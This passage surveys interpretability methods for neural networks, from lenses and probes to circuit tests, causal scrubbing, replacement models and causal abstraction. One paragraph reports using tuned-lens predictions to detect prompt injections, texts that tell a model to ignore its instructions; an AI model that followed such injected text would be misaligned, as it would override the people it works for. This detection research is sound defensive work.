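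Later work supports the basic finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe for "my piece" succeeds even on a single-layer Othello model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) takes it as established that the model represents the board linearly, and looks for neurons that follow rules about the board.

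### Reading the middle layers through the output layer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer adds its result to a running total, which is a list of numbers, and the output layer turns the final total into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the output layer to the total at a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. It needs no training or labels. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*.

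On GPT-2, the results often made sense. When the text ended at "GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction was "oreceptor" at one of the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" at later layers. Predictions from very early layers were sometimes nonsense, but from the middle layers on they mostly moved steadily towards the final prediction.

The method did much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method gave no plausible predictions for most layers of GPT-Neo. With BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had read last. It also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers of one GPT-Neo model, its average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions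 of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

These models may still form a prediction before the last few layers. As nostalgebraist had already pointed out, a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its activations at every layer. No information would be lost, but the output layer could no longer read the middle layers.

Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers, and the output layer takes the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "car". A middle layer stores them in the opposite order, and a later layer swaps them back. For a text about a cat, the middle layer might hold (0.1, 0.9), which the logit lens decodes as "car". Swapping the numbers first gives (0.9, 0.1), which decodes as "cat". Later layers may also add the same amount to the hidden state for every text, say (0, 0.5), and the logit lens leaves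 that out too.

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for both problems:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Here h is the list of activations, A is a matrix of weights that can reorder, rotate or stretch it, and b is a constant. A and b together are called a translator, and a separate one is trained for each layer. Each translator is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the true next token, so it is less likely to learn information the model lacks.

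The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens in every model tested, and it had a much smaller systematic bias toward certain tokens. In the largest Pythia model, a translator trained on one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers. The drop in performance tended to be smaller when the covariances of the two layers' activations were more similar (rank correlation −0.78). This is what one would expect if the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer.

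To check whether the lens depends on things the model also uses, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that mattered most to the lens and removed them from the model's activations. In one layer of a smaller Pythia model, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model (rank correlation 0.89). They found no direction that was important to the lens but unimportant to the model.

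The practical benefit of the tuned lens was less clear. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" used the sequence of predictions from layer to layer to detect prompt injections, which are texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions. The tuned lens was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks and mostly better than the logit lens. But a baseline that only measured how unusual one middle layer's activations were did at least as well as the tuned lens on eight of the nine.

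### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that making a lens better at predicting a model's output can make it worse at showing how the model reaches that output. They compared lenses on prompts with an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model has to work out that the planet is Mars. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the tuned lens gave "red" as its top token from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens showed "Mars", but only in the upper layers, and it gave meaningless fragments below layer 58.

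The tuned lens skips the intermediate step because its training rewards it for predicting the answer. If an early layer contains hints of what kind of answer is coming, the translator can learn to guess a likely one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also examined the translators in the first third of the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The grid A hardly changed the directions, and almost all of the lens's advantage came from the constant b, which is the same for every text. In those layers the tuned lens had learned which tokens are generally likely, not a change of coordinates. This result comes from a different model, so it doesn't refute the evidence of gradual drift in Pythia, but it means that better predictions alone are not evidence of a correct translation.

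Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures what the later layers do to an activation. In the two-number example, raise the second number in the middle layer by 0.1 and see what changes at the end. The first number rises by 0.1 and the second stays the same. Doing this for each number shows that the later layers swap the two, and no one has to train anything to predict an answer. In a real model the response is a large grid of derivatives, called a Jacobian:

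J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W stands for the weights of the output layer, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J changes nothing, this is the logit lens. J is an average over all positions in a thousand short texts, and it includes the effect on later positions as well as on the current one. Averaging matters because a model uses the same concept in different ways. For example, "spider" may make "eight" more likely in one text and "web" more likely in another. The average mostly keeps what these cases share, which is a higher chance that the model will produce the word "spider" at some point.

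The main test again uses questions with an unstated step. One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answers 8. The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

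When "spider" is swapped for "ant", the model gives the number of legs an ant has. This is more informative than if it had just said "ant", because the lens is built to find directions that affect what the model says. The "spider" direction might still contain a bit of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" to find the answer.

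The researchers also built a direction for each intermediate concept without the Jacobian lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They then split each direction into a part made up of a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of prompts, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from acting through the lens directions.

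On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps more reliably than the logit lens, and the tuned lens came last. At predicting the next token, the tuned lens was best and the Jacobian lens worst. This difference between tasks largely explains *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, in which a self-described beginner found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in every layer of the smallest GPT-2. Most of that comparison concerned the next token, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which is harder to dismiss, though the test computed its averages from far fewer texts.

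In the post, keeping only the largest 1% of the weights in J made the Jacobian lens win in 7 of 11 layers, but this success was misleading. Across 60 prompts, the lens's top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. The lens scored well because common tokens are often right, even though its output showed nothing about the text.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens mostly shows noise. Either these layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens fails to read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests this by treating some parts of the derivative calculation, such as the factor that rescales the activations, as constants, so that less error builds up on the way back through the layers. On the token "Verona", the new lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens placed it below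 rank 1,000. On "sushi", the new lens found "Japan" at layer 2 instead of layer 14.

In nearly all of the models tested, ablating the new lens's directions also damaged the models' answers more than ablating the Jacobian lens's directions. The new lens had no advantage in the smallest models, and the tests used open models rather than Claude. Still, the Jacobian lens itself was responsible for at least some of its failure to find readable content in the early layers.

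Anthropic's paper also argues that the lens reveals something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with conscious thought. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the lens can be useful whether or not that comparison holds. The review credits the hypothesis with some useful predictions but cautions against reading too much into after-the-fact explanations. Anthropic also published invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, one of which includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

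### Components with substitutes

Ablation can also understate what a component does, as Kevin Wang and colleagues found in 2022. They studied how the smallest GPT-2 model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and they measured how much higher it scored than "John".

When the researchers ablated three attention heads that seemed mainly responsible for the answer, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%. An attention head is a unit that copies information from one position in the text to another, and these three copied the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

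They found the reason by measuring each other head's contribution to the output before and after the ablation. Several later heads that normally contributed little had started to copy the name. Wang and colleagues called them backup heads. Suppose the three main heads contribute 3 points to a lead of 4, and everything else contributes 1. If the rest of the model contributes 3.8 after the ablation, the lead falls by only 0.2 points, or 5%, even though the main heads were contributing 3. This differs from simple redundancy because the backup heads change what they do once the main heads are gone.

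One possible cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. GPT-2 and Othello-GPT were both trained with it. Nanda saw hints of similar behaviour in Othello-GPT, where one component of the last layer normally lowered the score of a certain move, but lowered it less after an intervention elsewhere in the model. Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's predictions changed only when they changed the board directions in enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the intervention, or that the model repairs its own computation.

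In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found self-repair in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They ablated entire attention layers while the model recalled facts, and compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the output, read through the output layer much as the logit lens does. The total effect is how much the output changes after ablation. The two often disagreed, because later attention layers made up for part of the loss. Some late layers also normally reduced the score of the leading answer, and they reduced it less when that answer was already weaker.

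This second kind of behaviour doesn't require backup components. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied heads that lower the score of a token when earlier layers already predict it and it has appeared in the text. Removing the heads that predict "Mary" also weakens this suppression, so the score of "Mary" drops less than expected. This effect accounted for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task. "Self-repair" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since a good part of it may be a side effect of what the heads normally do.

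Researchers can detect such compensation by comparing the direct and total effects, or by checking whether later components change their output after the ablation.

### Days of the week on a circle

All the lenses and probes above assign a concept to a single direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that this can miss structure even when every direction works. They grouped related entries from sparse autoencoders and looked at the activations each group represented together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay roughly on a circle in calendar order.

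A circle is a convenient way to store something that repeats. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and place day d at the angle 360° × d/7:

position = (cos(360° × d/7), sin(360° × d/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so you need both coordinates to distinguish them. Adding two days means turning by about 103° from any starting day, which takes you from Saturday to Monday without a special rule. On a straight line, adding two days to Saturday would take you past the end of the week.

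A linear probe for a single day would not reveal any of this. Along the direction from the centre of the circle to Tuesday, Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero. A probe with a cut-off of 0.8 therefore picks out Tuesday perfectly, and the same method works for every other day. Someone with seven such probes might conclude that the model has seven separate features, and could not explain how it counts forward. This is nearly the reverse of the Othello case, because the simple readout succeeds here but the explanation built on it fails.

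Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by asking Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days after Monday. When they moved only the position on the circle from one day to another, the models' answers tended to change accordingly. This is good evidence that the models use the circle for these calendar questions, but it doesn't show that such shapes are common. A circle is also a fairly mild departure from the idea of directions, since two directions are enough to describe it.

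### Factual recall without an explanation

In the earlier cases, researchers found an assumption to replace and could test the replacement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was less successful in *Fact Finding* (December 2023), which tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls a fact. The team studied a narrow kind of fact, the sports played by about 1,500 athletes, in a medium-sized model, Pythia 2.8B.

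The team found that when the model reads an athlete's name, some early layers add the sport to the activations at the name's last token, where a linear probe can read it. Later attention heads then carry it to the answer. Most of the lookup happens in five layers, which contain about 50,000 neurons. The team tried but failed to work out how those neurons get from a name to a sport.

One hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise the combination of first name and surname and directly add facts about that person. Another was that the first of these layers combine the parts of the name into a kind of code, which the later ones look up. The experiments gave evidence against the pure version of both hypotheses. Instead, many neurons each made a small contribution for many athletes, without any clear intermediate steps.

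Superposition or a poor choice of units could produce this result. The team also took seriously the possibility that there is nothing further to find. The sport a person plays mostly can't be worked out from their name, so a model has to memorise it. If the 1,500 athletes were divided evenly and at random among three sports, recording who plays what would take about 2,400 bits (1,500 × log₂ 3), and no rule could shorten the list. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained to store such a list to do it in steps that a person would recognise.

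The experiments could not distinguish between these possibilities. The failure is evidence against a few simple explanations of how neurons store facts, but it doesn't show that the lookup is unreadable in principle. The team had no positive control, meaning a network of similar size that stores facts in a known, readable way, on which to test their methods. They suggested that it may be enough to know what goes into the lookup and what comes out, and to treat the layers in between as a table.

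## 2016 to 2025: Simplifying a model without explaining a different one

Treating a network's fact lookup as a table is a deliberate simplification. Every explanation leaves something out, because a complete description of a network would be the network itself. Researchers often explain a simplified stand-in, such as a short formula, a small subset of the components, or a second network that is easier to read. Their findings apply to the original only as far as the stand-in resembles it, and the resemblance has been hard to check.

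### Local surrogates and idealisation

LIME, a method from 2016, explains a single decision of a model without looking inside the model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula, called a local surrogate for the model, to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original input.

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by multiplying income by savings, both in units of $10,000. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 gets a score of 6. Near this applicant, a good surrogate would be

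score ≈ 6 + 2 × (income − 3) + 3 × (savings − 2)

For someone with an income of 3.1 and savings of 2.1, the surrogate gives 6.5 and the real score is 6.51. For someone with an income of 6 and no savings, the surrogate gives 6 and the real score is 0.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected that explanations like this "must be wrong". Nobody would need the original model if a surrogate agreed with it on every input. Where the surrogate disagrees, it describes a different model, and users may not know where that happens. Rudin concluded that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. The philosophical paper *SIDEs* (2024) quotes her phrase and tries to answer the objection.

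In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) replied that scientists use false models all the time. An idealisation is a deliberate distortion that makes something easier to understand. On this view, a surrogate can help people understand a model without matching it perfectly or even computing answers in a similar way.

But some idealisations fail. *SIDEs* contrasts the ideal gas law, a useful distortion, with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms spreads much further. RIVM later dropped the assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways.

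Both models contain falsehoods, but the problem with the Dutch one was that its distortion affected the comparison its users wanted to make, between farms and roads. Similarly, an applicant can use the loan surrogate to see what a slightly higher income would do, but it would mislead a regulator who asked how the bank treats people without savings. Rudin is right that a surrogate is wrong somewhere, and Fleisher is right that it can still be useful. Its usefulness depends on whether it is wrong about the question someone is asking, which researchers can only find out by testing it on that question.

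### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In explanations of a network's internals, the stand-in is often a circuit, a subset of the components supposed to be responsible for some behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study that discovered GPT-2's backup heads, also proposed three tests for circuits. Its circuit of 26 attention heads predicts "Mary" in the sentence about John giving someone a drink. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

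Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself by ablating everything outside it. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This average preserves the fact that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name occurred twice. They used averages rather than zeros because later components may rely on a head's usual level of activity.

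They then measured F, the average lead of the correct name over the other one in the model's scores. F was 3.56 for the full model M.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit C to perform like the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's lead.

**Completeness** requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. For every set K of heads in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects:

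|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

This is needed because a perfectly faithful explanation can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and answers correctly, with a lead of 4, if either of them works. An explanation consisting of one circuit also has a lead of 4, so it is perfectly faithful. But if K is that whole circuit, removing K reduces the explanation's lead to 0, while the model keeps a lead of 4 from the other circuit.

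**Minimality** requires that, for every head in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads such that removing the head makes a noticeable difference once K is gone. K is needed because a head's substitutes can hide the effect of removing it.

The circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads changed the lead by only about 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to establish, because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, the circuit and the model behaved similarly. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ widely, they found some with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original lead. These sets mixed heads of several types, with no known common feature.

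Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler baseline circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score. Its lead differed from the model's by only 0.1, so it was at least as faithful as the full circuit. Removing random sets or whole types of heads easily showed that it was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly in the harder search. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is the whole explanation.

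The circuit did suggest a way to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. With an extra sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

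### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can contain the right components even when the explanation of what they do is wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, tests the explanation. A hypothesis must state which property of the input each component's output depends on. If two inputs share that property, the component's outputs for them should be interchangeable. If the hypothesis treats a component as irrelevant, its output on any other input should be an acceptable replacement. Causal scrubbing makes these replacements throughout the network at once, choosing randomly among those the hypothesis permits, and measures how well the network still performs.

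Redwood Research illustrates this with inputs of three numbers and the question of whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and the third is irrelevant. Suppose that A actually outputs the amount by which the first number exceeds 3, or 0 if it doesn't, and B does the same for the second number. The network answers "yes" if A + B is at least 2. It gets all four of these inputs right:

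| Input | A | B | A + B | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) | 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| (8, 0, 4) | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| (4, 9, 2) | 1 | 6 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 2, 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

We now run the network on (8, 0, 4) and resample A. According to the hypothesis, A matters only through whether the first number is greater than 3, so replacing its output with its output on (5, 6, 7) or (4, 9, 2) should not change the answer. With the output from (5, 6, 7), A becomes 2, the sum is 2, and the answer is still "yes". But with the output from (4, 9, 2), A becomes 1, the sum is 1, and the answer changes to "no".

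The hypothesis was wrong because the size of A matters, not just whether it is zero. This dependence on size did no harm on the original data, where the second number was large whenever the first was only slightly above 3. Mean ablation would have missed the error, since it changes only components outside the circuit and A is inside it.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small network that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. A hypothesis scores 100% if the network performs as well after the replacements as before, and 0% if its answers become unrelated to the inputs. The claim that three particular attention heads pass on the important information scored 93%. A version that also specified what each head computes scored 72%. More specific claims permit more replacements, so they can fail in more ways.

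Redwood Research studied induction in another small model, meaning the ability to predict B after A when "A B" appeared earlier in the text. The usual simple account of how two attention heads do this recovered 35% of the performance. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised the figure to 86%.

These scores are hard to judge. In the parentheses test that recovered 72%, the network's loss (its average penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions) was 1.22. Giving every sequence the same probability of being balanced would have produced a loss of 0.57. The explanation did worse than a constant prediction by that measure, partly because the network is very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. One of the method's developers later wrote that it had been a mistake to think they knew how to interpret the numbers.

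A high score isn't conclusive either, because the replacements may improve the network's answers on some inputs and worsen them on others, leaving the average unchanged. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers, came to doubt that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of realistic models. The negative results led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability work a few months later.

### Stand-ins on new data

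All these tests use familiar kinds of input, but people often want an explanation to help them predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simplified versions of a model that match it on familiar data still match it on new data.

The experiments used small language models with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained on sequences of brackets such as ( [ ] { } ), with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The first head seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the right bracket.

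An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current position, the query, with a list for each earlier position, the key. It attends most to the positions whose keys match the query best. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head in three ways:

- **Dimension reduction.** They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, found the few directions that captured most of the variation, and discarded everything else.
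- **Clustering.** They sorted keys and queries into groups and replaced each one with the average of its group.
- **One-hot attention.** They left the keys and queries alone, but made the head attend only to the best match instead of spreading its attention.

These are common ways to make a network easier to look at, but it was unusual to put each simplified head back into the model and run it.

On new sequences with familiar bracket structures, simplified models that kept as few as four dimensions made the same predictions as the original model nearly 100% of the time. On sequences with unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified models' predictions differed considerably from it. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight dimensions got some cases wrong at depths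 11 and 12 that the original got right.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the key for an opening bracket has two numbers. The first is −1 at odd depths and +1 at even depths, and the second is a tenth of the depth:

| Depth | Full key | Simplified key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0.1) | −1 |
| 2 | (1, 0.2) | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.3) | −1 |
| 4 | (1, 0.4) | 1 |

The first number accounts for about 99% of the variance, and dropping the second makes no difference in a sequence that only reaches depths 1 and 2. But if brackets at depths 1 and 3 are both open, their simplified keys are identical, and the head can no longer select the right one to close. Friedman and colleagues found something similar in the trained models. Whether a depth was odd or even was a prominent feature of the keys, and the simplified heads often attended to a bracket an even number of positions away from the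 right one.

One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the model on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the model handles deep nesting. A simplified model can therefore match the original on several tests with new data and still differ from it on another.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models to predict the next character in Java programs, and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, using only cases that the original model got right. Agreement was consistently higher for Java than for the unfamiliar languages. The difference was larger for closing brackets and for repeated words, such as a variable name that had appeared earlier, than for spaces and Java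 keywords. In the most extreme case, when one head was simplified to 16 of its 64 dimensions, predictions on repeated words stayed the same 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in unfamiliar languages. That head seemed to perform induction, copying what had followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

The gap did not appear in Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. For the copying head, agreement was only 75% even on familiar data, so nobody would have mistaken the simplified version for a close match. The models were also small, although simplifying a whole circuit instead of one head could make the gaps larger.

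Dimension reduction depends on the data used to choose the dimensions, so including more varied data might help. But the method keeps the dimensions that vary most, which may not be the ones that most affect the model's output. A feature that varies little in ordinary text may still determine the answer in an unusual case, and people worried about safety often want to predict unusual cases.

### Anthropic's replacement models

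In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built much larger stand-ins at Anthropic. In each layer of a language model, attention heads move information between positions and a block of neurons then processes each position separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the neurons' output from their input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each dictionary entry reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoders had 10 million entries for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

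In the demanding test, the transcoder replaces the neurons throughout the network, while attention works as usual. In the 18-layer model, the most likely next token after this replacement matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Errors in one layer affect the input to the next and can build up.

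To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a closer stand-in for the original model, called the local replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, and the denominators that rescale the activations. Both keep the values they had when the original model read the prompt. They also add error nodes, which hold the part of the neurons' output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. If the neurons output 10 and two dictionary entries contribute 6 and 3, the error node contributes the remaining 1.

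With these additions, the stand-in reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because it would still be exact if the transcoder contributed nothing and the error node contributed 10.

Freezing makes the remaining calculation simple enough to trace. The effect of one dictionary entry on another is

effect = (activity of the earlier entry) × (weight of the connection)

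and the effects on an entry add up to its total input. Ameisen and colleagues draw the entries and their effects as an attribution graph. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to entries that promote their first letters, and from there to the answer.

The graph's error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back to one ends there. The graph also doesn't show why information moved between positions, only what moved, because attention is frozen. In the example, the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method can't show.

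The researchers use two scores to measure how much of the calculation the dictionary entries account for. The completeness score gives partial credit for each important node whose inputs come mostly from entries and tokens rather than errors. (It is unrelated to Wang's completeness test.) The replacement score is stricter and counts paths that run from the prompt to the output without passing through an error. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph, typically removing about nine in ten nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.

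These scores describe the stand-in, so Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original works the same way by changing activations in both and comparing the results. When they ablated one entry's direction in the original model, the sizes of the effects on other entries had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. One layer after a change, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, and the size of the stand-in's response could end up badly wrong. Larger dictionaries did worse in this respect, although they reproduced the neurons' output better.

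Here too, a graph that is easier to read can be less accurate. For a prompt that asks which country has Copenhagen as its capital, separate transcoders showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark entries reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated steps, which made the graph much easier to read. If the original model has this chain, the simpler graph is wrong about how it works. Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses to check with experiments on the original model, and the evidence supports that more modest use.

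### Making the model itself simpler

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to understand from the start, so that the explanation describes the network itself and not a stand-in. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few connections is less able to mix unrelated features, the problem illustrated by the toy model of superposition.

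"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" trained models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

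The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the answer.

A circuit for nested lists led to a prediction that the model would make errors on longer inputs. The model must close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another tests whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes the list with two brackets. In 40 tokens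 they give only 0.05, so the model should wrongly close the same list with one.

Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model, not just the circuit, fails on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability fail too. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused the model to make mistakes. The explanation correctly predicted behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find it, which is the kind of test that Friedman's stand-ins failed. However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they explained by hand because these seemed simple, and each took about a day of work.

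The circuits are still simplifications of the sparse model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. For some tasks but not others, they could replace each node's activity with one of two values, which should be possible if the node only represents the answer to a yes-or-no question. Replacing the irrelevant nodes' activity with values from random inputs also reduced the circuits' performance much more than using averages did. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

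Later work suggests that the simplicity extends to single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will never match the most capable systems. Sparse models are therefore useful for reverse-engineering those systems only if they help us understand dense models. Both kinds of model fail on long lists, which is encouraging. They also predict the same tokens poorly, but that is weaker evidence, since they could do so for different reasons.

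Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. A sparse model bridged in this way is a stand-in for the dense model, so it needs the same tests as any other stand-in.

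### When any network matches any algorithm

Many of these methods compare a network with a simpler description by translating between the two. In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if changes to the algorithm's variables correspond to changes in the network's activations. Geiger (2025) uses this theory to describe circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders, steering and other methods in the same terms.

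The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on two inputs, take the part of the activations that supposedly represents some variable, and copy it from one run into the other. If the algorithm is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. The share of interventions that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Since variables rarely have dedicated neurons, researchers first train a map that transforms the activations so that each variable has its own coordinates. Most studies use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one.

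Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map is unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation leads to each possible output.

It is easy to see why these are enough. Take a network that has learned nothing about whether two digits are equal, but happens to give each pair its own activation:

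| Input | Activation | Equal? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.37 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.81 | No |
| (1, 0) | 0.12 | No |
| (1, 1) | 0.55 | Yes |

A sufficiently flexible map can work like this table. It identifies the input from the activation and looks up whether the digits are equal. After the swap, it converts the new value into an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The intervention succeeds even though the map compared the digits instead of the network. Flexible probes have the same problem.

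Sutter and colleagues found that this happens in practice. With flexible maps, randomly initialised language models reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with Mary and John. The smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm. On a simpler equality task, random networks reached over 80%. An earlier study had found that the first layer of a trained network was easier to match to the algorithms than later layers, but this difference disappeared when Sutter and colleagues used more powerful maps.

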